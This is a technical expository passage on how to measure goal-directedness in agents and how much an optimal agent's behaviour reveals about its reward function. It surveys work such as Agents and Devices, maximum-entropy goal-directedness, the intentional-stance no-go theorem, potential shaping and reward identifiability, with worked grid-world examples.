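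Someone who has the map of one such environment, but not the amounts, needs 500 bits to write down the best policy, one for each crossroads. Writing down the policies for a hundred environments one by one takes 50,000 bits. But the agent only has to know which of two states gives the larger amount, so a ranking of the 1,000 states, which takes about 8,500 bits, determines the best choice at every crossroads in every environment. The full table of amounts, at 32,000 bits, is also shorter than the list of policies. Rewarding the agent for doing what π does saves no bits, because each environment needs a new reward function. If going left at the seventh crossroads is best on one map, it is as likely as not to be wrong on the next.

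The agent's behaviour is now a *rule* that takes the map of an environment and returns a policy for it. A rule that chooses correctly in every environment of this kind cannot be much simpler than the ranking. With the rule, one can supply maps that offer a choice between any two states, see which one the returned policy reaches, and so sort all 1,000. The rule and a short sorting program therefore describe the ranking. If the ranking takes 8,500 bits, the rule needs about as many, minus a constant for the sorting program.

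Choices between roads with uncertain destinations reveal the rest of the goal. Suppose one road leads to a particular state for certain, and the other leads to the best state with probability $p$ and otherwise to the worst. The value of $p$ at which the agent switches roads shows how far the particular state lies between the worst and the best. Testing enough values of $p$ gives the amounts to any number of decimal places, though the choices don't determine the unit of measurement or the zero point.

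Nothing the agent does can reveal the unit or zero point of its rewards. Amin and Singh call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition rule and discount factor. They prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when you can get one from the other by multiplying every reward by the same positive number and then adding the same constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. They represent each group of equivalent functions by the one whose rewards run from 0 to 1, or by all zeros if every state has the same reward.

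Their main result is that an observer who may choose the environments can recover an optimal agent's goal up to this equivalence, provided that the goal is not constant. They are concerned with identifying rewards, not with description length, but a true version of the third claim follows from their result. Let ρ be a rule that returns an optimal policy for the goal $R$ in every environment, and let $[R]$ be the standard member of $R$'s group. A program can run ρ in suitably chosen environments, apply the identification procedure to the policies it returns, and print $[R]$. For goals written to a fixed number of decimal places on a given set of states,

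$$K([R]) \le K(\rho) + c.$$

Any rule that pursues the goal everywhere must therefore contain the goal's information. If we count behaviourally equivalent goals as one, a complex goal has only complex rules. Constant rewards are not a counterexample. An agent with no preferences may behave as if it had some other goal, so nobody can identify its indifference, but its standard reward is zero everywhere, which takes almost no bits to describe.

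Every simple goal also has a simple rule, since a planner with the goal built in is a rule of this kind. The simplest rule for a goal is therefore as complex as the goal, up to a constant. This is the same equality as in the single-environment case, but $R_\pi$ no longer makes it trivial, because the goal has to account for how the agent's policy changes with the environment.

For networks, this lower bound is more robust than the earlier upper bound, which very likely fails in the environments that Allender and colleagues constructed. A network with $m$ one-byte parameters can be described in about $8m$ bits, so it needs at least about 4,000 parameters to carry out a rule that needs 32,000 bits. A time limit can only make the required network larger, so the lower bound still holds.

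The bound is weaker for an agent that does well but not perfectly. Suppose the agent rounds each of the 1,000 amounts to one of 32 equally spaced levels. That takes five bits per state, or 5,000 bits in all, and the agent loses at most about 0.016 at a crossroads. A policy that approximately achieves a complex goal can therefore be much simpler than one that achieves it perfectly.

The range of environments matters even more. An agent needs nearly all of the 32,000 bits if it has to handle uncertain roads, about 8,500 if it only chooses between certain destinations, and none if it only ever faces the left-right environment.

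## When does it help to say that a policy has a goal at all?

Every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function, such as one that rewards the agent only for doing what it already does. A chess champion, a thermostat and a fixed table of randomly chosen moves can therefore all be described as maximising a reward. Anyone who thinks that only some of these have goals needs a further condition, and Dennett looks for it in what an observer gains by talking about goals.

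Daniel Dennett distinguishes two main strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we predict from the laws of physics and the way the thing is built. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. We can take either stance towards anything, so the choice depends on which is more useful for prediction.

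*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses several examples to compare goal-based and mechanical descriptions of a system. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch the heating on when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that picks strong moves even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short. So on this view, describing a system as having a goal can be justified even if the system merely reacts.

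Several researchers have proposed numerical measures to replace such intuitions. Since every policy fits some reward, each measure needs a way to avoid making every system look purposeful. MacDermott and colleagues say a measure can either penalise complicated goals or exclude the system's own actions from what a goal may refer to. The measures are easiest to compare when applied to a table of random moves, a program that always makes the same move, and a competent planner.

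### Short descriptions

One proposal is that a policy has a goal if a short goal generates it. If $D$ describes the environment, $p$ is a procedure that reads $D$ and returns a reward function, and a planner $P$ turns that reward into the policy, the earlier upper bound becomes

$$K(\pi \mid D) \le K(p) + K(P) + c.$$

In a maze, $p$ might be "1 for the exit, a small penalty for every other cell". The right-hand side stays the same however large the maze is, but a table of random moves needs a new entry for every new cell. "It is trying to get out" is a compressed description of what the planner does in every maze, and the random table has no such description.

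"Always go north" is shorter still, yet few people would say that a program with this policy has a goal, so a short description is not enough. One reply is that the supposed goal is too local, because it concerns only the program's own output, and we usually think of goals as being about the world. The program also does nothing to make sure it can keep moving north.

This reply works only in the right environment. On an open grid, a program that always goes north acts optimally for the goal of being in the top row, which is a goal about the world, so we can't tell it from an agent with that goal by watching them. If we put a wall with a gap in it across the middle of the grid, the agent goes round through the gap, while the program pushes against the wall for ever.

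Kosoy's measure also takes into account how well the policy performs. As a formula, the score is

$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,\,\zeta}\left[\;\min_{\pi' \text{ at least as good as } \pi} C(\pi') \;-\; C(U) \;-\; D(\zeta)\right].$$

Here $U$ is a goal, ζ is a set of beliefs about the environment, $C$ measures complexity, and $D(\zeta)$ measures how far those beliefs depart from a standard starting point. "At least as good" means that π′ achieves at least as much of $U$ as π does, if the beliefs are right.

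The program that always goes north scores close to zero because it is already a very short policy, so a short policy can always do as well as it does. The random table scores no higher, because short policies do as well as it does on any simple goal, and a goal that singles it out is about as long as the table.

The planner's score is bounded by a constant if $C$ is description length and the environment is finite. This bound disappears if $C$ counts only policies that answer quickly, and a perfect solver of Feng and Zhong's 3-SAT tasks would then probably score very high. The measure therefore matches intuition only if $C$ limits computing time.

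### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into rival explanations of the same behaviour and use Bayes' rule to choose between them. A *device* is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a goal combined with a nearly optimal policy for it. If $x$ is the sequence of inputs and $y$ the sequence of actions, and both explanations start out equally likely, then

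$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

$M_d$ is the probability of the actions averaged over all the devices on the observer's list, and $M_g$ is the same average over agents.

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and its own last move (four possible moves), so it is a table with 24 entries. There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ such tables. An agent's goal is to reach one particular balloon. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over the possible values of ε.

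The table below gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so the explanation with the lower figure is better. Each point of difference multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

| What the system did | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
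| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

After the straight run, an agent is about 940 times as likely as a device. After the clumsy run, it is about 100,000 times as likely, because this balloon is hard to reach and a reactive table would rarely get there. Neither explanation fits random movement well, but the device is more likely, with a probability of 92 per cent.

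A program that always makes the same move is easy to classify as a device. Suppose it pushes north against a wall for 25 steps, and that for each balloon a single other move would have been best. The device formula gives this behaviour a probability of about 1 in 3,300, and the agent formula gives it about 1 in 2 × 10¹³. A planner heading for a balloon looks like an agent, and so does a table that stores the planner's moves, because the formulas use only the moves.

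The result depends on which agents the observer allows. In another run, the system set off towards one balloon and then switched to another. When the observer allowed only agents whose goal never changes, the device explanation scored 64.5 and the agent explanation 92.1, where lower is better. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, and the agent explanation's score dropped to 30.3.

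An observer could try to avoid such choices by listing every computable device and giving each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where ℓ is its length in bits, but this would limit how strongly behaviour could favour an agent. A planner with a goal built in is also a computable device, and it is longer than the goal by only some constant $c$. So $M_d$ is always at least $2^{-c} M_g$, and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed $2^c$ to one, however long the observer watches. In a programming language with planning built in, $c$ would be close to zero and nothing could look much like an agent.

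The same trick works in the other direction if the observer also lists every computable goal. A deterministic device can then be described as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what the device does. The penalty to the agent explanation is only another constant plus a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the trajectory's length. (This step is an inference from the formulas, not a result in *Agents and Devices*.) So with unlimited lists on both sides, which explanation the observer favours depends in large part on the choice of language.

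Orseau and colleagues suggest using a speed prior for devices, which penalises a device for the time it spends planning. The agent explanation would have no such penalty, so almost everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. They offer this only as an example of a correction, and there is no theoretical reason to choose a factor of two in particular.

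### How well does a goal predict the mouse?

MacDermott and colleagues dispense with the rival list of devices and compare the goal's predictions with pure chance. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and the name refers to the policies that make the predictions. For each level of success at the goal, the measure uses the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible about the agent. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies $\pi_\beta$. For a known goal $U$, the score is

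$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log_2 \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log_2 \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The first logarithm shows how well the goal predicts each action, the second shows how well a blind guess would do, and β is set to whatever value predicts best. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits.

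The mouse makes a single choice between two directions, so a blind guess gives each direction a probability of ½. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction also gives the cheese 80 per cent, and the score is

$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and a mouse that goes there half the time scores 0. The score is the average evidence, per choice, that the mouse cares about cheese and isn't choosing at random.

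When the goal is unknown, the observer picks a *target*, which is some feature of the outcome, and takes the highest score over all goals that depend only on that feature. The score depends heavily on which target the observer picks. The next table gives the scores of several mice when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

| Mouse | Target: getting the cheese | Target: which side it ends up on |
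| --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left scores zero for seeking cheese but gets the maximum score for wanting to be on the left. This is the same "always go north" problem, but the observer can now see which target produces the high score. The mouse that avoids cheese scores 1 because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would mark such cases, but they leave it out for simplicity.

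If the target is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including a fixed table of randomly chosen moves. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the target is outcomes, most random tables on a large grid score below the maximum, since no goal about outcomes can explain all their moves. A planner with a unique best action in every state gets the maximum, which is $\log_2 |A|$ for each decision. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, so a score of 20 bits on one task and 10 on another does not mean the first system is twice as purposeful.

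One test of the measure used a small grid where the agent had to walk beside a cliff in a gusty wind. With a single target square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 (in natural-log units, each about 1.44 bits). Widening the target to three squares cut the score to 16.8. More policies do well when the task is easier, so success is weaker evidence of a goal.

In the other experiment, acting at random one time in ten cut a policy's score for the intended goal to only 2.4. This is presumably because a soft-optimal agent rarely makes serious mistakes, such as stepping towards the cliff, while this policy made serious and minor mistakes equally often. A search over other goals found one that scored 26.1. The measure therefore depends on the pattern of errors as well as the goal, and a clumsy agent may look nearly aimless if its errors differ from those of a soft-optimal agent.

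In practice, the method also requires the observer to run other policies in the same environment, so recordings alone are not enough. The computation may be infeasible for large problems.

### How many goals does the policy serve?

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* approaches the problem by counting. Some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others. The paper defines the goal-directedness of a policy as a likelihood ratio:

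$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{drawn as an optimal policy for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{drawn at random from all policies})}.$$

For example, in a world of two cells, A and B, an agent can stay where it is or move to the other cell. There are therefore four deterministic policies, and a random draw picks each with a probability of 25 per cent. If each of the four possible transitions gets a random reward between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9, going to A and staying there is optimal for about 34 per cent of reward functions, as is going to B and staying there. Always moving between the cells is optimal for about 29 per cent. Staying wherever the agent starts is optimal for about 3 per cent, because the two cells must be almost equally good. Dividing these percentages by 25 per cent gives scores of about 1.36 for each of the first two policies, 1.17 for always moving and 0.12 for always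 staying.

"Always stay" and "always move" both repeat a single action, but one scores ten times as much as the other. Random tables score 1 on average in any environment, because the probabilities in the numerator must sum to 1. A planner that goes to a good spot and stays there scores highest in this example, but only by a little because the world is so small.

In larger worlds nobody can count the rewards directly. The paper instead trains a classifier on policies, half of them optimal for random rewards and half drawn at random. If the classifier gives a policy probability $q$ of coming from the optimal half, Bayes' rule gives $G = q/(1-q)$.

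The experiments used 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions, in which it was possible to stay put in every state. How often a policy stayed put was the most useful clue to whether it was optimal or random, followed by how many states it could reach. Optimal policies stayed put less often and could reach more states. Combining these clues improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a neural network did no better than a simple logistic classifier.

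The paper connects these clues with *power-seeking*, a tendency to keep many future states within reach, which earlier work had found in optimal policies. The two-cell world suggests why staying put counts against a policy. When rewards are random, some other state usually has a better reward, so staying in place is rarely the best choice. But an agent that wanted to stay where it was would get a low score for the same reason, however competently it resisted being moved. $G$ measures how many goals a policy would suit, which can differ from how strongly the policy pursues one.

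The paper also proposes variants with *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero for most transitions. A sparse reward takes few numbers to specify, so sparsity stands in for simplicity. A policy that is optimal for a sparse reward also has to look further ahead. The main text and a figure caption differ on which of the ratios the ten-state experiments tested, so it is unclear what those experiments show about sparse rewards.

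A final experiment extends the idea to a language model with seven billion parameters. The researchers trained copies of it on school mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, and others from only one or ten tokens. A classifier that read the copies' internal activity could still rank them by how sparse their training signal had been after training on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse training has a detectable effect on a model's internal activity, but the researchers only assume, by analogy with sparse rewards, that a copy trained on one token per answer is more goal-directed.

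### If the actions had different effects

All of these measures can give the same score to a planner and a table that stores the planner's moves. In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a test that can tell them apart. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the test counts a system as an agent if it adapts to changes in how its environment works. Suppose pressing the left lever now opens the right-hand door. A mouse that wants what is behind the left-hand door, and can tell that the levers have changed, will press the other lever.

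A system can be described by a rule ρ that takes an environment E and returns a policy. The system passes only if ρ(E) changes when E changes in a way that matters to the goal. The random table and the program that always goes north fail because their moves are the same in every environment. The table of perfect noughts-and-crosses moves also fails when three in a row becomes a loss, while the minimax player passes.

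The test's result may depend on how much time the system has to adapt. A trained network with fixed parameters may keep pressing the old lever, even though it would learn to press the new one if training continued. Anyone applying the test has to decide whether the training process is part of the system.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test requires the observer to label some variables as *mechanisms*, meaning the rules by which the environment works, and others as ordinary events, but leaves open what makes something a mechanism. They show that one can draw the mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, and that the test finds an agent only in the version that has them. They further object that the test gives a yes or no answer, whereas Dennett's view suggests that agency comes in degrees, and that the test is theoretical and can't readily be run on a real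 system.

Yet they concede that testing the agent in changed environments has an advantage over their own measure, which depends on the situations the agent actually gets into. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. If a goal still predicts the agent's behaviour after the environment changes, that is better evidence that the agent really has that goal than a fit in the original environment alone.

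### A mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MacDermott and colleagues' measure using variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese. No strategy then gets more cheese than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random can't be distinguished from one that is seeking cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot influence, as with the missing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score here, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But the score measures evidence, and zero bits is a reasonable result when nothing the mouse does could tell us whether it likes cheese. The objection would be damaging if the score instead measured how close the mouse came to the maximum.

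Another variation replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether the theorem applies, because the mouse still makes a choice that leads to different intermediate states. If the only target is ending up in the black hole, both moves have the same value, so the soft-optimal policy chooses each with equal probability at every β and the score is zero. If the target includes the route, the score can be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how the observer sets up the model, and MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence among their measure's limitations.

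Their most serious objection is about how precisely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or not to be hungry. We can always add another condition to a goal's description, and in most situations the longer and shorter descriptions predict the same behaviour.

The cliff experiment contains an example of this. When the target region had four squares, the optimal policy scored 18.9 for the goal the experimenters had used to produce it. A search over other goals found a narrower one that scored 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that covered only those squares predicted its moves much better.

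MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. An instrumental goal, pursued only because it helps to reach something else, can therefore look just like a final one, which makes the agent's final goal even harder to identify.

A defender can answer that we can often tell such goals apart by changing the situation. For example, we can block the nearest target squares and see whether the agent heads for the others, or offer cheese to a well-fed mouse. But each experiment separates only the goals that would lead to different behaviour in it, and some finer distinctions will always remain.

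Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each may be reasoning about the other's reasoning. The measure treats everything outside the agent as environment. This is adequate if the second mouse follows a fixed rule, however sophisticated, because the rule can be counted as part of the environment, but it is less adequate if the second mouse changes its rule whenever the first changes its policy. Game theory's methods for this case quickly require too much computation to be practical.

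Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. A score describes how well a model fits a system, and a different model would give a different score. MacDermott and colleagues can accept much of this, since on Dennett's view a system has a goal if assuming one helps predict its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as useful tools so long as researchers state their assumptions. The two groups still disagree, mainly about how often those assumptions hold outside toy examples.

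### Could anything fail to be an agent?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) raise a more general doubt in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They let the observer attribute beliefs as well as goals to a system, and those beliefs may describe a world quite different from the real one. They combine the supposed world and the goal in a *teleo-environment*, which takes the system's actions, returns what the system senses, and at each step either signals success or doesn't. The system need not sense that signal. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once.

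Every policy then fits some attribution. In an imaginary world where success is impossible, for instance, all policies are equally good. A stricter condition is that the goal and beliefs *specify* the behaviour, meaning that they make it the only optimal policy. McGregor and colleagues report that all deterministic policies meet this condition and no others do. The proof that every deterministic policy meets it works by attributing to the system the belief that any departure from what it actually does will make success permanently impossible. A policy that randomises fails the condition because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, those policies are optimal too.

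They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". The theorem allows any deterministic behaviour at all, so it gives an observer no special kind of behaviour to test for in agents. In the more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say their work calls into question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle in the way *Agents and Devices* proposes.

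The framework still puts some limits on how attributed beliefs may change. Suppose an agent's first step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and leads to world X, and otherwise fails and leads to world Y. The agent cannot sense which world it is in. In X it must take action A to succeed again, and in Y it must take action B to succeed at all. A second success adds nothing, so the best choice is B. The agent then acts as though it were certain of being in Y, although it is nine times as likely to be in X.

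McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always describe such an agent as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as long as the update also assumes that no success has yet occurred. The observer can instead describe the same behaviour with ordinary updating by changing the attributed goal so that success can happen only once. Both descriptions are permissible, and the behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

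The no-go theorem rules out any yes-or-no test that allows unlimited goals and beliefs. It does not refute Dennett's criterion, which concerns which description predicts better and how much effort it takes to use. If an observer attributes to an agent the belief that every departure from its actual behaviour means permanent failure, the observer can't predict anything from that belief without first writing out the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to rank attributions, and that they would rarely expect this attribution to be useful.

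They suspect that the missing ranking will come from *bounded rationality*, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power. Such limits can change which policies a goal specifies. A driver who can't remember how many exits he has passed may do best to turn off at each one with a certain probability, so that a random policy is the only optimal one available to him. The observer's limits matter too, since a goal is most useful to someone who can't follow how the agent works internally.

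Until there is an agreed ranking, the observer has to restrict which goals count. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, the system that turned at every wall counted as a device by a wide margin, but the only goals on the list were four balloons. If the list had included "keep moving without bumping into anything", the same walk could have been good evidence of an agent.

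## If an agent acts optimally, how much of its goal does its behaviour reveal?

Many different goals fit an agent's behaviour even when an observer knows the environment exactly, knows that the agent is optimal, and has seen its whole policy, including what it would do in states it never reaches.

An observer who knows the agent's whole policy can already predict everything it will do in this environment, but knowing the goal helps predict what it will do if the environment changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change with the regulations they face, so a model that only records their old decisions gives bad forecasts once the regulations change. Someone who knew the rewards behind the old decisions could work out the new decisions. Amin and Singh add that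 an observer may want a reward function simply to understand the agent. Describing an agent by its goal instead of its policy also saves description length, but only when one goal has to serve many environments.

### The rewards that fit a policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the basic test in 2000, and Amin and Singh restate it for rewards that depend only on the state. Write $R$ as a column of numbers, one for each state. Let $T_a$ be the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from each state to each other state, and let $T_\pi$ be the same table for an agent that follows the policy π. The value of each state, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from there under π, is

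$$V = R + \gamma T_\pi R + \gamma^2 T_\pi^2 R + \dots = (I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy π is optimal for $R$ exactly when

$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

In words, from every state, the policy's action leads somewhere at least as valuable, on average, as any other action does.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every line of the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, so zero reward fits every policy in every environment. If two reward functions fit a policy, so does their sum.

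For example, take three cells in a row. The agent can step left or right, and stays where it is if it hits an end wall. Its policy is always to go right. With γ = 0.9, Ng and Russell's condition comes down to two inequalities:

$$R_{\text{right}} \ge R_{\text{middle}}, \qquad R_{\text{left}} \le 0.1\,R_{\text{middle}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{right}}.$$

If the right-hand cell pays 1 per step and the other two pay random amounts between 0 and 1, both inequalities hold 95 per cent of the time. So the policy shows that the right-hand cell is the best and very little else. Payments of 0.9, 0.5 and 1, from left to right, are consistent with the policy, and so are payments of 0, 0.5 and 1. But if someone walls off the right-hand cell, an agent with the first set of payments will go left, and an agent with the second will stay in the middle.

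### Paid to reach the middle

Some rewards look very different but lead to the same behaviour even when the map changes. Suppose that entering the right-hand cell now pays 1 and ends the trip, and that all other moves pay nothing. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

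With potentials of 0, 5 and 0 for the three cells, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left to middle | 0 | 4.5 |
| Middle to right | 1 | −4 |
| Middle back to left | 0 | −5 |
| Into the left-hand wall | 0 | 0 |

The agent's best policy under the shaped rewards is still to go right, even though someone who read those rewards as a list of likes and dislikes would conclude that it wants to reach the middle cell and avoid the end. From the middle, finishing gives a reward of −4 and turning back gives −5. A round trip from the left-hand cell to the middle and back earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. The direct route earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, the same as under the original reward.

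This works because the potentials cancel. The agent gains a cell's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so the only term left along any path is −Φ of the starting state. That term is the same for every policy, so it can't change which policy is best. A cell that ends the trip needs a potential of zero, because the agent never leaves it and so would never lose what it gained by entering. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and two co-authors proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition rule.

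The cancellation depends on the discount factor. With the shaped rewards in the table, an agent with γ = 0.5 earns 4.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 by going straight to the end, but about 2.67 by moving back and forth forever between the left-hand and middle cells, so it never finishes. Under the original reward, it would still go straight to the end. Lowering the discount factor therefore makes the two goals produce different behaviour, which no change of map could do.

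### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh divide the observer's uncertainty into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity cannot be removed by any experiment. It covers the reward's unit and zero point, and the possibility that the agent is indifferent. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the environment never made the agent choose between the things the observer wants to compare. Shaping fits neither kind, because Amin and Singh's rewards depend only on a state, while a shaped reward depends on where a move starts as well as where it ends.

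Their example of experimental ambiguity is an agent on a grid that takes a shortest path to a cell x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another cell, y, is worth a little too, and the agent goes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Both goals fit the whole policy. Moving the walls reveals that y is worth something. In a further maze, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, which gives the observer some idea of the cells' relative worth.

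An observer who can build any environment needs only a few to estimate the agent's goal closely, because each one can offer the agent a separate choice in every state and the observer sees all the choices at once. With 100 states, seven environments find the best state and seven more find the worst. Ten more, which offer lotteries between the best and worst states, place every other state to within a thousandth of the range between them. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

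Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only move a maze's walls, and suggest always choosing the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They prove that this comes close to the best possible strategy, though it needs a modest number of extra mazes.

In their simulations, one cell of a 10-by-10 grid was worth 10, five cells were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any cell's estimated value averaged more than 5, even for the best combination of maze and settings. Guessing 5 for every cell would have done slightly better, with a largest error of exactly 5.

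### What mistakes reveal

A soft-optimal agent reveals more of its goal than an optimal one because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much worse those actions are. If a soft-optimal agent with β = 10 goes east 2.7 times as often as north, an observer can infer that east is worth 0.1 more. Watching an optimal agent go east would show only that east is at least as good as north.

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much an observer can learn from such an agent. They use the version of soft-optimality in which the agent also values keeping its choices random, and assume that the observer knows β. The observer may pick any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy and also makes $v(s)$ the soft value of each state:

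$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The first two terms add up to the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the immediate reward. The policy determines the first term but does not restrict $v$.

In an environment with 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, the values of $v$. By the formula, any two reward functions that fit the policy differ only by shaping, averaged over where each action might lead. If the agent is optimal, reward functions that fit its policy can also differ in other ways.

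One simple choice is to set $v$ to zero everywhere. The reward for an action is then the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, divided by β. This is a soft version of rewarding the agent for doing what it already does. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of inference methods implicitly makes a similar choice, and so treats the agent as short-sighted.

An observer who sees soft-optimal policies for the same reward in two environments can determine that reward up to an added constant, provided the environments' transition rules or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The environments don't differ enough if one potential in the first and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one, because the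 observer then can't tell the two rewards apart. Cao and colleagues warn that when the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

An observer can sometimes recover the reward from behaviour in a single environment. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and that actions have deterministic outcomes. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, exactly when a chain of links connects every pair of states.

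A chessboard on which the agent must step to a neighbouring square every turn fails this test, because each step takes the agent from one colour to the other. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from that of every black square does not change the agent's behaviour. If the agent can stay on the same square by bumping into a wall, it no longer has to change colour every turn, and the observer can recover the reward.

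A deadline can help an observer identify the reward function, just as a second discount factor can. With one move left, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward and the final reward, but with more moves left it also depends on the rewards in between. An observer who knows the final reward and sees how the policy changes as the deadline approaches can often recover the reward function up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states in which seven steps are enough.

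### When the remaining doubt matters

Ambiguity about an agent's reward is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the evidence would give the same answer in that use. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare sources of evidence, such as demonstrations and choices between trajectories, with the uses of a learned reward. For each source and each use, they ask which changes to the reward make no difference.

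The next table applies this idea to planning. It follows from the results above and assumes that trips never end.

| What the observer doesn't know | Same environment | New transition rule | New discount factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit and zero point | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Shaping, if rewards belong to moves from one state to another | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead |
| Shaping, if rewards belong to actions | Harmless | Can mislead | Can mislead |
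| Which of the rewards that fit an optimal policy is the true one | Harmless, unless the chosen reward leaves ties | Can mislead | Can mislead |

An example shows how the two rows on shaping differ. Suppose the observer of the three-cell row records the shaped reward as "trying to go right from the left-hand cell gives 4.5", and someone then locks the door to the middle cell. An agent that plans with this recorded reward will push against the door forever, because each push gives it 4.5. If the observer had recorded "getting from the left-hand cell to the middle cell gives 4.5", pushing against the door would give no reward.

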